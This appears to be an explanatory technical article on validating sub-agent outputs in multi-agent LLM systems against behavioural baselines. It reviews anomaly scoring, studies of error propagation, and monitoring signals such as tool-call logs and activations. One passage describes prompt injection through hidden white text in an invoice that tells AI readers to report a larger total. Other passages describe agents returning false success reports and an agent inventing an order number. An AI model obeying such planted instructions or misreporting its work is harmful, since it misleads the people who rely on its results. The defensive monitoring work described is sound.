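# Checking sub-agent results against behavioural baselines before an orchestrator uses them

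## The check between a sub-agent and its orchestrator

A multi-agent system is software in which two or more AI agents work on connected tasks. An agent in this sense is a large language model together with a program that lets it act. The model plans a step, the program carries the step out with some tool (a web search, a database query, a file edit), the outcome goes back to the model, and the loop repeats until the task is complete. In one common design an orchestrator, which may itself be an agent or an ordinary program, splits a job into tasks, assigns them and combines the results. A sub-agent receives one task from the orchestrator and returns a result to it. The point at which one agent's output becomes another agent's input is a handoff, and whatever the orchestrator goes on to do with the result lies upstream. (Authors who picture agents as a linear pipeline call the same direction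 downstream.)

Baseline checking places a validator between the sub-agent and its orchestrator. The validator compares each result, and the work that produced it, with a record of how the same sub-agent normally behaves on that kind of task. If the difference is too large, the validator flags the result before the orchestrator uses it.

Companies have so far adopted such systems unevenly. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) draw on consultations with online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups. As of mid-2026, they had not yet seen companies deliberately connect agents across several business functions. Coding tools were further along and already started worker agents to handle parts of a programming job in parallel. Some companies were also developing tightly limited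 agents that turn submitted documents into structured data.

### What the orchestrator receives

In Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, the main agent (the orchestrator) holds a short description of each available sub-agent and delegates when a task matches one of them. The sub-agent works in its own context window (the text that a model can take into account at one time), with its own instructions, tools and permissions, and returns only a summary. Anthropic recommends this for side tasks that would otherwise fill the main conversation with search results, logs and file contents that nobody will need again. The design deliberately saves space by keeping the sub-agent's searches, failed attempts and source documents out of the orchestrator's context, so the orchestrator doesn't see how the sub-agent reached its result.

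A sub-agent's result may be a passage of text, a structured record, a changed file or just a statement that the task is complete. A program can check a structured record field by field and compare a changed file with its earlier version. Free text is harder for a program to check, and it can check a statement of completion only by examining the run that produced it.

A company might pay its suppliers through an orchestrator that schedules payments. The orchestrator passes each invoice to a sub-agent and requests the total. The sub-agent opens the file, finds the amount due, looks up the supplier in the company's records and returns a record with the supplier's name, the invoice number, the currency, the total and the due date. The orchestrator then schedules the payment. If the invoice is for €1,240 and the record contains €12,400, the orchestrator can't detect the error from the record alone,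 because every field has a value and the total is a well-formed number. A run that misses its goal without an error, a crash or any other visible sign is a silent failure. If the sub-agent also reports that it has completed the task, the silent failure is a false success.

### From a finished run to a decision

Before it can compare anything, the validator needs one label for the sub-agent that did the work and another for the task class. A task class is a group of tasks similar enough that one description of normal behaviour fits them all. Short digital invoices from regular suppliers might form one class, while scanned invoices in a foreign language would need another because reading them takes more steps even when all goes well.

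Next the validator measures the run, which is one execution of a task by a sub-agent, including its messages, tool calls and final result. Research papers often call this a trajectory. The orchestrator does not load the run, but the software that hosts the sub-agent can log it, and the validator measures it from the log. For an invoice, the validator might record the number of tool calls, the time taken, whether the sub-agent opened every page, and the invoice total.

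The check then compares the measurements with the baseline, which is the recorded distribution of the same measurements from past runs of that sub-agent on that task class. The baseline should contain only trusted runs, meaning past runs that some outcome confirmed as successful, such as an invoice payment that matched the supplier's monthly statement. Otherwise, old mistakes would enter the record as normal behaviour. The comparison produces an anomaly score, which measures how far the run or result is from its baseline. In a very simple version, the score is the number of standard deviations from the average. If trusted invoice runs use six tool calls on average, with a standard deviation of one, then a run with two calls scores 4.

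The validator compares the score with a threshold and passes any result that scores below it. If a result scores above it, the validator can warn (pass the result on with a note attached), hold (keep the result from the orchestrator until a further check clears it) or escalate (send it to a person). The company might set a warning at 3 and a hold at 4, and send every held invoice above €10,000 to the accounts department.

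All of this assumes that the sub-agent's behaviour and tasks still match the baseline. Drift is a change over time in what a sub-agent does or in the tasks it receives, and it makes an old baseline wrong. When the company switches its sub-agent to a newer model that needs only two tool calls per invoice, every good run looks suspicious.

### Two older forms of the check

Programs that test a result before using it go back to *System structure for software fault tolerance* (Randell, 1975), which set out the "recovery block" to help systems recover from leftover design mistakes in their software and from occasional hardware failures. *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques* (Melliar-Smith, 1983), a report for NASA, explains the mechanism in detail. A recovery block contains a main routine, one or more alternative routines for the same job, and an acceptance test, a true-or-false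 condition that the computer evaluates when a routine finishes. If the condition holds, the program continues. If it fails, the computer restores the state from before the routine began and tries the next alternative. When no alternative is left, the whole block fails and the block around it must recover. The test need not prove the result correct. In Melliar-Smith's example, the test for a sorting routine requires that the numbers are in order and that their sum has not changed, because checking that they are the same numbers would take more work. A faulty routine that turned 3 and 2 into 1 and 4 would therefore pass.

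In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues instead used examples to define normal behaviour. They wanted to detect break-ins on Unix computers by watching a running program's system calls, the requests it makes to the operating system to do things like open or read a file. For each program, they slid a short window along the calls from normal runs and recorded which call followed which, and at what distance. They then counted the pairs in a new run that were missing from the record. In their worked example, changing one call in a sequence of eight produced 4 mismatches out of a possible 18, or 22%. They built the record for the mail program sendmail from 112 specially written messages. With windows of six calls, ordinary runs of other programs differed from this record by roughly 5% to 32%. Successful attacks on sendmail and the printing program lpr, each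 measured against its own program's record, differed far less, by 0.3% to 5.3% with windows of eleven calls. Forrest and colleagues noted that a working system would need a threshold, and that they had made no provision for normal behaviour to change.

A baseline validator sits where Randell put the acceptance test and uses something close to Forrest's method. Its standard is what Randell, Lee and Treleaven (1978) call "acceptability", which is lower than correctness. They illustrate it with a stock-control program, which can't protect itself against data that are valid but incorrect and so can't ensure that its records match the actual stock. Forrest's method is less certain to work for AI agents than for Unix programs. Forrest and colleagues expected regular behaviour because most programs have fixed code, with system calls at fixed places in it. A language model generates its steps afresh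 on each run, so two good runs on the same invoice may differ. Whether agents are regular enough for a useful baseline therefore needs to be measured for each sub-agent.

### How to measure a validator

Suppose the invoice sub-agent returns 1,000 results in a quarter, 50 of them are bad, and the validator flags 78. These invented figures show how the usual measures are related.

| | Flagged | Passed | All | Measure |
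|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad results | 40 | 10 | 50 | Detection rate: 40/50 = 80% |
| Good results | 38 | 912 | 950 | False-alarm rate: 38/950 = 4% |
| All results | 78 | 922 | 1,000 | Precision: 40/78 = 51% |

The detection rate is the share of bad results that the validator flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of good results that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged results that are bad, which is what reviewers will notice. It also depends on how often the sub-agent fails, so a validator can look worse to its reviewers just because the sub-agent has improved. If only 10 of the 1,000 results were bad and the validator's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, it would flag 8 bad results and about 40 good ones, and precision would fall to about 17%.

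All three numbers are measured at a single threshold. Lowering it catches more bad results but also flags more good ones. Researchers use AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare scoring methods without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad run scores as more anomalous than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If two bad runs score 9 and 4 and three good runs score 1, 3 and 5, the bad run scores higher in five of the six possible bad-good pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

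How high the detection rate has to be depends partly on how many results each agent builds on. Melliar-Smith worked this out for recovery blocks nested inside one another, and the same arithmetic fits orchestrators whose sub-agents have sub-agents of their own. Let *f* be the small chance that a block's own code creates an error, *g* the chance that the acceptance test misses an error, and *M* the number of inner blocks on which each block relies. If there is at least one alternative to try after a detected error, the chance *E* that a block passes on an undetected error is approximately

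*E* = *g* × (*f* + *M* × *E*ᵢₙₙₑᵣ),

where *E*ᵢₙₙₑᵣ is the same chance one level down. Everything turns on the product *gM*. The validator in the table misses 20% of bad results, so *g* is 0.2. With four sub-agents under each agent, *gM* is 0.8, and the chance of an undetected error levels off however many layers there are. With six it is 1.2, and the chance grows with every layer. Melliar-Smith warned against treating the model as a prediction of real reliability. It assumes that the routines and the tests fail independently, which he considered unrealistic for some faults: a design mistake shared by all of them defeats the scheme. A validator built on the same language model as the sub-agent invites that problem.

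### Deviation and cause

A sub-agent can return a bad result for at least three reasons. It may make a mistake, such as taking the subtotal before tax for the total. It may correctly process wrong input from a tool or data source, such as a digit misread by the text-recognition program or an old record from the supplier database. Hostile content may also corrupt the run. For example, an invoice can contain an instruction for any AI agent reading it to report a larger amount, perhaps in white letters on a white page. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

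A baseline measures how far a result deviates from normal, which is a poor guide to the cause. An invoice total ten times the supplier's usual amount gets the same score whether the sub-agent misplaced a decimal point, the scanner software dropped one, the supplier planted an instruction, or the supplier sent a correct bill for a whole year's service. In the fault-tolerance literature, Randell and colleagues describe a detected error as only a symptom, and add that many other faults could have produced it even when the cause looks obvious. Deviation scores can also rank a nuisance above an attack. In Forrest's measurements, two mail accounts misconfigured to forward messages to each other in an endless loop, with no attacker involved, produced 2.3% abnormal sequences, while a successful attack through an old sendmail alias produced 0.3%.

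What to do next still depends on the cause. Retrying may well correct a misread subtotal, but it will probably not help if the supplier database is out of date. If the invoice itself carries the hostile instruction, retrying exposes the sub-agent to it again.

### Official guidance

Reid and colleagues recommend a check at this point in the system but do not specify a baseline. Their controls for errors that spread from agent to agent include anomaly detection on intermediate outputs, in which software examines the data at each handoff for signs that something has gone wrong. The software can apply fixed rules, such as limits on format or range, or use a separate language model as a judge to flag implausible outputs. Neither method requires a record of the sub-agent's past runs, although such a record would be a sensible source for the limits. Reid and colleagues class the control as "recovery"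 because it acts on a failure already under way, and they pair it with checkpoints that let the operator return the agents to the last known good state.

Reid and colleagues put more weight on prevention, above all on structured handoffs, in which agents exchange records with pre-agreed fields instead of free text. This makes an empty field immediately visible, and the fixed format gives engineers a place to attach logging and evaluation. Such a format is close to a precondition for a validator, since a distribution of invoice totals is far easier to build when the total always arrives in the same field. Reid and colleagues leave the choice of controls to the organisation, which has to weigh the cost of each against the harm a failure would do. They refer readers to other guidance on the weaknesses of individual agents, including the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*, from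 the software-security organisation OWASP, and advice from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance.

Their report also identifies a "task verification gap", which arises when checks cover each agent's own work but no agent compares the final output with what the user wanted. They propose separately checking the final output against the original task. A validator at the handoff does not do this, so the orchestrator could schedule payment for goods that never arrived even if the validator found every invoice run normal and every total was right.

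## What happens to an error that passes a handoff unchecked

An error is harder to catch in the orchestrator's finished work than at the handoff, because the orchestrator has since changed what it received. Suppose the invoice sub-agent returns €12,400 instead of €1,240. At the handoff, anyone with the invoice can compare the two numbers. The orchestrator then adds the amount to the month's spending with that supplier, calculates the percentage change from the previous month, and writes in a report to management that costs have risen sharply. To check that claim, a reviewer has to trace it back through the percentage and the monthly total to the invoice, and the report may contain none of these.

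Across 95 failed runs, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports a median of five recorded hops between the origin of an error and its first visible symptom. In the failures taken from Who&When, a public collection of failed multi-agent runs, an invented fact surfaced after a median of 5 steps. A misread observation, such as a misread invoice, surfaced after a median of 8.5, although only ten cases support that number. In Magentic-One, a multi-agent system from Microsoft, 90% of failed runs contained evidence that contradicted the error, but no agent used it.

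### A wrong figure in a four-agent pipeline

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, measured how an error loses its checkable form. They built a chain of four agents that writes financial analyses. A Researcher extracts figures from company filings, an Analyst computes yearly changes and ratios from them, a Writer turns these into 300 to 500 words of prose, and a Reviewer checks the prose for internal consistency. Each agent receives only the previous agent's text, so no agent after the Researcher sees the filings.

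The chain worked on 140 questions from FinanceBench, a public set of financial questions with expert answers. After the Researcher finished, a program altered two or three of its figures per question, 346 in all. It moved dollar amounts and other large numbers up or down by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points. Singh and Pawar then had two checkers search every agent's output for the errors. The language model gpt-4o, acting as a financial auditor, searched without access to the correct figures. A lookup program compared the numbers with FinanceBench's answers and evidence passages, and with the Researcher's output before the alteration, allowing a difference of 1%.

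| Output examined | Model judge | Lookup program | At least one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Both detection rates fall most between the Researcher and the Analyst, where raw figures become ratios. Many different pairs of figures can produce a yearly increase of 8.3%, so the ratio alone isn't enough to tell whether the original figures were right. The rates fall again when the Writer turns the ratios into prose. The Reviewer barely changes them because it edits the text without converting anything. What each agent does to the content therefore affects detection more than how far the error has travelled along the chain.

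In the final text, 82 of the 346 errors (23.7%) escaped both the judge and the lookup program. Singh and Pawar write that every error was detectable in the Researcher's output, but the combined detection rate there was 97.7%, so both methods missed about eight errors that one or the other found later. The decline in detection may overstate how much harder the errors became to see, because every percentage in the table is a share of all 346 errors, including any whose wrong figure a later agent left out. That happens often. When Singh and Pawar ran the chain on another model without any checks, about 39% of the wrong figures had gone by the end.

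### Errors of a believable size

A judge without the correct figures can only assess whether a number looks plausible. Singh and Pawar gave the auditor's task to four more models, using only the Researcher's output, where the errors were still raw numbers. Detection ranged from 51.4% for Meta-Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 87.0% for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. All four models caught altered percentages more often than altered dollar amounts. Gemini-2.5-flash caught 98.0% of the altered percentages and 69.6% of the altered dollar amounts, and even the strongest model, Qwen3.5, caught 98.0% and 85.6%.

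Singh and Pawar's explanation is that a shifted percentage often looks absurd, while a large company's costs could easily be an eighth higher than they are. Their example is Boeing's cost of goods sold, reported as $71.2 billion when the true value was $63.1 billion. The explanation is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because the program altered percentages and dollar amounts by different rules and only 49 of the errors were percentages. The Boeing error of 12.8% is also smaller than the 15% minimum in their protocol. A better test would vary the size of the error among dollar amounts alone. The result still suggests that baseline checks could miss plausible errors, because they also compare a number with what is usual.

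### The same check, early and late

In their third experiment, Singh and Pawar ran all four agents on gemini-2.5-flash and compared three arrangements: no check, one check after the Reviewer, and a check at each of the three handoffs. Each check, which they call a gate, is a program that matches numbers without calling a language model. When a gate at a handoff finds a wrong figure, it adds a note with the correction and passes the text to the next agent.

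| | No check | Check at the end | Check at each handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected errors that survived in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports with no surviving injected error | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Correction rate | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Quality rating (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method, but their comparison puts the end check at an unnecessary disadvantage. No agent came after the end check, so they designed it to detect errors without correcting them, and the report counted as finished whatever the check found. This design makes a survival rate close to that of no check almost inevitable. A company could instead hold a report that fails the final check. In the first experiment, the lookup program found 91.9% of the errors in the Researcher's text and still found 67.1% in the Reviewer's.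 That difference of about 25 percentage points is a fairer estimate of how much early checking improves detection than the 42 points between 58.4% and 16.2%. Early checking also helps if the orchestrator acts as it goes along, because a final check can't stop a payment that has already gone out.

The gates caught 266 errors, but in 87 cases (32.7%) the wrong figure disappeared and the next agent failed to carry the correct one forward, which left a gap in the analysis. Singh and Pawar attribute most of the drop in quality to these gaps. Their quality rater judged internal consistency without having the correct figures, so it could score a fluent report built on a wrong number above an accurate one with a number missing. The gates rejected a correct figure only once in the 266 interventions, which is a precision of 99.6%, not a false-alarm rate of 0.4%.

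A note attached to a result helps only if the next agent uses it. Singh and Pawar suggest putting the correct value directly into the agent's context, which is possible only when the validator knows that value.

### Why the later gates found so little

Singh and Pawar offer a formula for the share of errors that survive a chain of gates. If *s*ₖ is the share that escapes gate *k*, they multiply:

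*P*(survival) = *s*₁ × *s*₂ × *s*₃ = 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 10.6%.

They compare this product with the measured survival of 16.2% and attribute the difference to rounding, unit conversion and reformatted numbers. But the product should equal the share of errors that escaped every gate, not the share that survived, because a wrong figure can drop out of the text without any gate catching it. Together, the gates caught 76.9% of errors, so 23.1% escaped, more than twice the prediction.

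The counts show where the formula fails. The gate after the Researcher caught about 261 of the 346 errors and missed 85. If the other gates had missed errors independently of the first, the gate after the Analyst would have caught 51.7% of those 85, and the gate after the Writer 10.7% of the remainder, roughly 48 between them. They added 5. The correct calculation uses conditional probabilities:

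*P*(escapes all) = *P*(escapes 1) × *P*(escapes 2 and 3, given that it escaped 1) = 85/346 × 80/85 ≈ 23.1%.

An error that escaped the first gate had a 94% chance of escaping the other two. The formula gives 0.483 × 0.893, or 43%. The gates miss largely the same errors, as one would expect when each is the same program with the same matching rule. If the Researcher writes a number in a form that the program can't match, the Analyst may well keep that form. This is the shared weakness that Melliar-Smith warned of in his model of nested recovery blocks. *Maat* (2026) similarly treats *p*ⁿ, a common calculation in which *n* agents each succeed with probability *p*, as only an intuition, because later agents reuse what earlier ones produced and can amplify an early defect.

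If the later gates found almost nothing new, their detections must have been mostly repeats. The first gate flagged 75.4% of the errors, but 70.2% of the wrong figures were still in the Analyst's output, so the Analyst evidently repeated many of them despite the notes. The next gate flagged them again, and only about a quarter remained in the Writer's text, compared with 65.9% in the chain without checks. Repeating a correction seems to have helped even where the gate detected nothing new. Singh and Pawar advise putting resources into the first gate and call the last one economically unjustified when resources are short. They did not run the chain with the first gate alone, which would have shown how much the repeats contributed.

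The reported escape rate of 89.3% for the last gate doesn't measure how hard errors are to detect in prose. It counts all 346 errors, though about three quarters of the wrong figures had already gone from the text before that gate. The last gate flagged about 37 errors when about 85 were still present. If all the errors it flagged were among those 85, it caught about 43% of what it could have caught.

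Extra validators at later handoffs will not multiply protection if they use the same measurements and baseline, but they may still help when an orchestrator or a later agent ignores an earlier warning.

### Reference values are not a baseline

The gates compared figures with reference values, the known correct figures for each question, and accepted a difference of up to 2%. A program making this check can reject $71.2 billion because the filing has $63.1 billion. If it had only a behavioural baseline, it could reject the figure only for being unusual, or because the Researcher had worked in an unusual way to get it.

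The experiment could not have tested the second possibility. The program altered the figures after the Researcher had finished, so the Researcher's tool calls and working time were those of a normal run and showed no trace of the error. A sub-agent that misreads a filing by itself might leave some trace in its behaviour, such as a page it never opened. For both reasons, the 76.9% of errors caught by the gates is not an estimate of how many a baseline validator would detect. The argument for checking early still applies, because a validator can measure a raw amount, and the run that produced it, most directly when the sub-agent returns its result.

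The errors are also synthetic and all concern figures in one domain, and the agents ran on gpt-4o-mini and gemini-2.5-flash, which newer models have since overtaken. Singh and Pawar didn't test errors below 5%. They think these may be more common in some fields, and a matcher with a 2% tolerance would probably catch them less often. The agents also passed free text to each other. Structured handoffs, which Reid and colleagues recommend, might keep the raw figure available to every agent and so prevent part of the loss. Singh and Pawar leave the comparison between free text and structured handoffs to future work.

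### When later agents correct the error

In other chains, later agents remove errors. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten general subjects, including photosynthesis, black holes and the Roman Empire. They split every answer into single claims and scored each from 0 (full factual support) to 1 (none), combining a comparison with reference facts and a language model's judgement. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last.

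They also followed claims from one agent to the next. The next agent corrected 35.2% of them, weakened 19.4%, preserved the false content in 21.3% and made it worse in 7.3%. It deleted another 11.4%, and 3.8% were good claims that it damaged or removed unnecessarily. Part of the improvement therefore came from removing content, and factual accuracy fell slightly over the same three steps, from 0.789 to 0.769. In the same comparison, a single agent given retrieved documents had a higher factual accuracy of 0.815 but a worse support score of 0.352.

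Another possible reason for the fall in the score is that the models writing later simply give better-supported answers. GPT-5.3 apparently always wrote first in the main runs, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third, judging by how each model's average matches the average for its position. A smaller comparison of all six possible orders helps separate the effect of the model from that of seeing earlier answers. The final score ranged from 0.263 to 0.338 and depended mostly on which model came last. But GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 and 0.338 in last place, against about 0.42 in first, so seeing earlier answers seems to help. Jamshidi and colleagues also describe chains of five and seven agents and runs with injected errors, but give no results for them.

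Their findings are compatible with those of Singh and Pawar because the later agents in the two studies had different information for correcting errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, every agent saw the original question and all earlier answers, and a model's training may have covered where photosynthesis takes place. In the financial chain, the Analyst had only the Researcher's text and no independent source for a company's costs. An orchestrator that receives an invoice total without the invoice likewise cannot check the total against its source.

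### Structures other than a chain

Having more sub-agents under an orchestrator does not mean more protection against errors. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) points out that the sub-agents work on different subtasks, so no other agent's result can contradict a wrong one. The orchestrator can then spread the error, which makes the handoff into the orchestrator the last point where one check can protect all the sub-agents. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes tests in which the experimenters planted a false statement in the first agent's instructions and counted how many agents adopted it. In star-shaped workflows, where one central agent communicates with all the workers, the statement reached the workers in a sudden jump once the central agent had accepted it.

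Giving several sub-agents the same task provides some redundancy if they don't share their mistakes. Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, notes that sub-agents often inherit the same source, so a large majority can reflect one error. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *From Local Errors to System Failures*. They tested three Qwen models in six workflows, including a chain, a vote, a debate and a hierarchy, on questions whose answers require facts from several documents. They ran each question once normally and once with an injected error. When the error was in the agents' shared input, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model and averaged over the workflows. It fell by about 2 to 4 points when only one agent received the error.

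The effect of the error also depended on the workflow. With Qwen2.5-14B and the error in the shared input, accuracy fell from 0.34 to 0.28 in the feedback workflow, which sends later agents' output back for a fixed number of rounds. It fell from 0.38 to 0.08 in the mesh workflow, which has many connections between agents. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a similar result from another fault-injection study, MAS-FIRE, in which workflows with a feedback loop neutralised more than 40% of the faults that made a linear pipeline collapse.

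A lost or damaged message does less harm when the evidence can reach the deciding agent by another path. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dropped, delayed or corrupted messages between agents in more than 29,000 runs. Flat workflows completed 53.0% of tasks under these faults, compared with 3.3% for sequential and 3.2% for hierarchical ones, mainly because they provided such alternative paths. In a matched comparison, switching to the flat workflow fixed 19.3% to 27.0% of the failed runs, while changing the language model fixed at most 4.5%. Of the failures with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate signal, and the share rose to 76.2% when a message arrived with part of its content missing. The study tested delivery faults rather than wrong answers by agents, but an orchestrator that receives an incomplete record has the same problem in both cases.

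Yu and colleagues also tried to use measurements of single agents to predict how far an error will spread. For each agent, a language model scored how much the error had changed the input and the output, separately for four kinds of error. They used these scores to estimate two matrices. Matrix *A* relates changes at the source and in earlier agents' outputs to changes in an agent's input, and matrix *M* relates changes in that input to changes in the agent's output. To make the prediction, they apply *A* and then *M* at each agent in turn and add up the contributions of all the paths to the final answer. In a single chain with one kind of error, this reduces to a product, as in Singh and Pawar's formula, but the factors are the sizes of changes in the text rather than the chances that an error escapes a gate.

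The predictions ranked the experimental conditions well, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.85 between predicted and measured spread, compared with 0.36 to 0.58 for a single matrix fitted directly from source to final answer. The average size of the prediction error improved much less, from 0.25–0.26 to 0.22–0.24. The measurements were not fully blind, because the scoring model also received labels describing the injected error, though it was told not to use them as evidence.

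The same approach can help to find the agent where a fault began. Yu and colleagues take the decline in each agent's work and subtract the part that the decline in its inputs would explain:

*r*ᵥ = max(0, Δ*h*ᵥ − Σᵤ *w*ᵥᵤ Δ*h*ᵤ).

Here Δ*h*ᵥ is the decline at agent *v*, the sum runs over the agents that feed it, and *w*ᵥᵤ is the estimated influence of agent *u* on agent *v*. The agent with the largest remainder is the suspect. When Yu and colleagues made one agent return only a placeholder, this method identified it 77% of the time, with a false-positive rate of 5%. Choosing the agent whose own work had changed most succeeded 43% of the time, with a false-positive rate of 23%. A validator that scores each sub-agent only against its own baseline works like the second method, and may flag an agent that did normal work on bad input. To make the subtraction, Yu and colleagues used a healthy run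 of the same task as a comparison, which a baseline validator lacks.

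## What a baseline records, and for which tasks

A baseline validator uses measurements from many earlier runs of similar tasks instead of a single healthy run of the same task. It can only catch failures that change something it measures. Some measurements require only the returned result, others require the log of the sub-agent's work, and the most intrusive one requires access to the language model's internal values.

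### Format and required fields

The check that takes the least work covers the form of the result. For the invoice record, the validator tests whether all five fields have a value, whether the total is a number and whether the due date is a real date. A sub-agent that stops early may leave a field empty, and one that adds a sentence of explanation may make the record unreadable to the next program. The orchestrator can run this check itself, since it already has the result.

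IBM Research built AgentFixer, a set of fifteen checks for multi-agent systems. In the paper *AgentFixer*, Mulian, Galanti and colleagues (2026) attribute nearly 38% of the task failures they observed to output that the next component could not parse.

SentinelAgent, a security design for US government agencies, makes the check formal. A central program, which is not a language model, approves each delegation from one agent to the next. Patil (2026), in *SentinelAgent*, sets out the rules as a Delegation Chain Calculus of seven properties, one of which is output schema conformance. Each permission *s* that an agent holds comes with a set *T*ₛ of output types that the agent may return. The output passes if

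*output* ⊆ ⋃ *T*ₛ,

where the union runs over all the agent's permissions. In words, every type tag on the output must appear in at least one of the sets, and the program blocks any tag that does not. In Patil's example, an agent with permission to read records may return record data, a summary or a count. It makes a permitted database call but returns a demographic profile, so the program blocks the output.

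The condition applies only to the tags. Patil acknowledges that an output of the permitted type "eligibility_result" passes even if it contains biased reasoning. A decision about the wrong applicant would also pass, as would €12,400 in a field that accepts any amount. Because of the union, an agent with permissions for two jobs can also do one job and return a type meant for the other. In Patil's benchmark, this check alone caught 20 of 150 simulated attacks. That number depends heavily on the choice of attacks, because Patil designed both the benchmark and the defence and built each attack category so that some check could catch it.

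### Fixed rules and learned norms

A well-formed record can still be inconsistent. If it includes the line items, the validator can test whether they and the tax add up to the total. With items of €1,000 and tax of €240, a total of €12,400 fails. This fixed rule holds for every valid result, so the validator needs no past runs and can reject a result for a single violation. The orchestrator can apply the rule too if it requests the line items as well as the total. The rule misses errors that leave the figures consistent. A sub-agent that overlooks one item and adds up the rest returns a consistent record with the wrong total, much like the faulty sorting routine in Melliar-Smith's example.

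A range is more often a learned norm, which describes what is usual in trusted runs. If a supplier's last forty invoices were each between €900 and €1,600, a total of €12,400 deserves a second look but may still be correct. A learned norm will always flag some good results, and it can miss errors that fall within the range, such as a total misread as €1,420.

Fixed rules and learned baselines are easy to confuse. Credit notes have negative totals, so a validator that enforces "an invoice total is never negative" as a fixed rule will reject every one of them. The opposite mistake is to learn a baseline for something that should be a fixed rule, such as line items adding up to the total. If a few trusted runs contain rounding differences, a validator that learns the usual gap may accept a small gap caused by a misread digit.

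### Length, time, cost and steps

Beyond the result itself, the simplest measurements describe how much work the sub-agent did. A run gets shorter when the sub-agent gives up early or skips pages. It gets longer and more expensive when the sub-agent repeats a failing search or gets stuck in a loop. The orchestrator can measure the length of the result and how long it took to arrive, but the number of steps is recorded only in the log, and the cost is in the log or the model provider's bill. Time is the least reliable of these measurements because it also depends on how busy the provider's servers are.

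The norms that security software uses for employees are little help in setting baselines for agents. An executive at the security vendor Exabeam points out in TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence* that an agent may legitimately work at 3 am and contact dozens of services within seconds.

Failed runs can be longer or shorter than successful ones, depending on the task. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied an agent that served simulated customers of an airline and a retailer. They counted a run as successful if the company's database ended in the right state. In most failures, the agent stopped without doing what the customer needed, often after passing the customer to a human. Failed runs were longer than successful ones on airline tasks, where the agent worked longer before it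 gave up, and slightly shorter on retail tasks.

### Tool calls, their order and their errors

A log of tool calls shows, at least in outline, how the sub-agent reached its result. If the invoice sub-agent returns a total without opening the file, the log will contain no call to open it, even though the returned record is complete. Hostile text in an invoice may lead the sub-agent to call a tool it never normally uses, and the log will show that call too.

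Fixed rules cover part of this. SentinelAgent gives each agent a list of permitted calls and blocks all others. Such a list can't catch a required call that is missing, or permitted calls in an unusual order. To check the order, a validator can record which tool follows which in trusted runs, then calculate the share of tool-to-tool transitions in a new run that are absent from that record. Naagarajan and Streif tested a score of this kind that also counts how often a tool follows itself. The method resembles the one Forrest and colleagues applied to system calls. It suits loops and detours better than omissions, because a sub-agent that gives up without reporting it may neither repeat a tool nor make a new transition.

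A baseline should also record errors. Naagarajan and Streif searched each tool's reply for words such as "not found", "invalid" and "denied". In one retail run, the agent tried to exchange order #W0000000, a placeholder it had never looked up, and the shop's system replied that no such order existed. But an error by itself may not be unusual. Naagarajan and Streif report a tool-error rate of 0.44 on airline tasks and 0.72 on retail tasks, in data where most runs failed. A validator therefore needs to know how many errors good runs contain.

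Only the sub-agent's host can record its tool calls, so if another company runs it, the orchestrator's owner may see only the request and the reply. Logs are often incomplete even within one organisation. In a survey of more than 380 security and technology professionals by Salt Labs, part of the vendor Salt Security, only 12.5% said they could consistently trace an agent's complete path from instruction to outcome, according to ITPro's *AI agents have a mind of their own*. That question covered all agents and every tool between them, so more companies can probably log the runs of a single sub-agent.

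### Distance of the text from past texts

A program can also measure how much a text differs from those in trusted runs. It converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. It averages the embeddings of the trusted texts and measures the angle between that average and the new text's embedding. Naagarajan and Streif did this with everything the agent wrote during a run. Anyone with that text can do the same, but the orchestrator may have only the final summary.

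The text distance grows when the sub-agent returns an apology, a refusal or an answer to a different question. It hardly changes if €1,240 becomes €12,400, since the two records are otherwise identical. The retail agent's exchange request with the invented order number read like an ordinary one, so its text stayed close to the trusted average. When Naagarajan and Streif used a different language model to play the customer, the text distance lost most of its ability to separate failed runs from successful ones.

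### The model's activations

Activations are the numbers that a language model computes internally as it processes text. Naagarajan and Streif recorded them at the model's last layer, just before the agent took each step. For Llama-3.1-8B, the model behind their main results, this gave 4,096 numbers per step. The other models gave between 3,584 and 8,192. They calculated each number's mean and standard deviation over trusted runs and scored a new step by

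*z*ₜ = ‖(*h*ₜ − *μ*)/*σ*‖₂ / √*d*,

where *h*ₜ is the list of activations at step *t*, *μ* and *σ* are the trusted means and standard deviations, and *d* is the length of the list. The score is a kind of average distance from normal, in standard deviations, that gives extra weight to large deviations. If a model had only four activations, and they lay 1, 1, 1 and 5 standard deviations from their means, the step would score √(28/4), or about 2.6. The run receives the score of its most unusual step.

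The invented order number produced strongly abnormal activations, although the text looked normal. In another run, the agent's only action was to transfer the customer to a human immediately, which was clearly abnormal in the text but produced unremarkable activations. Confidently giving a wrong answer to an arithmetic question generally changed the activations less than giving up did.

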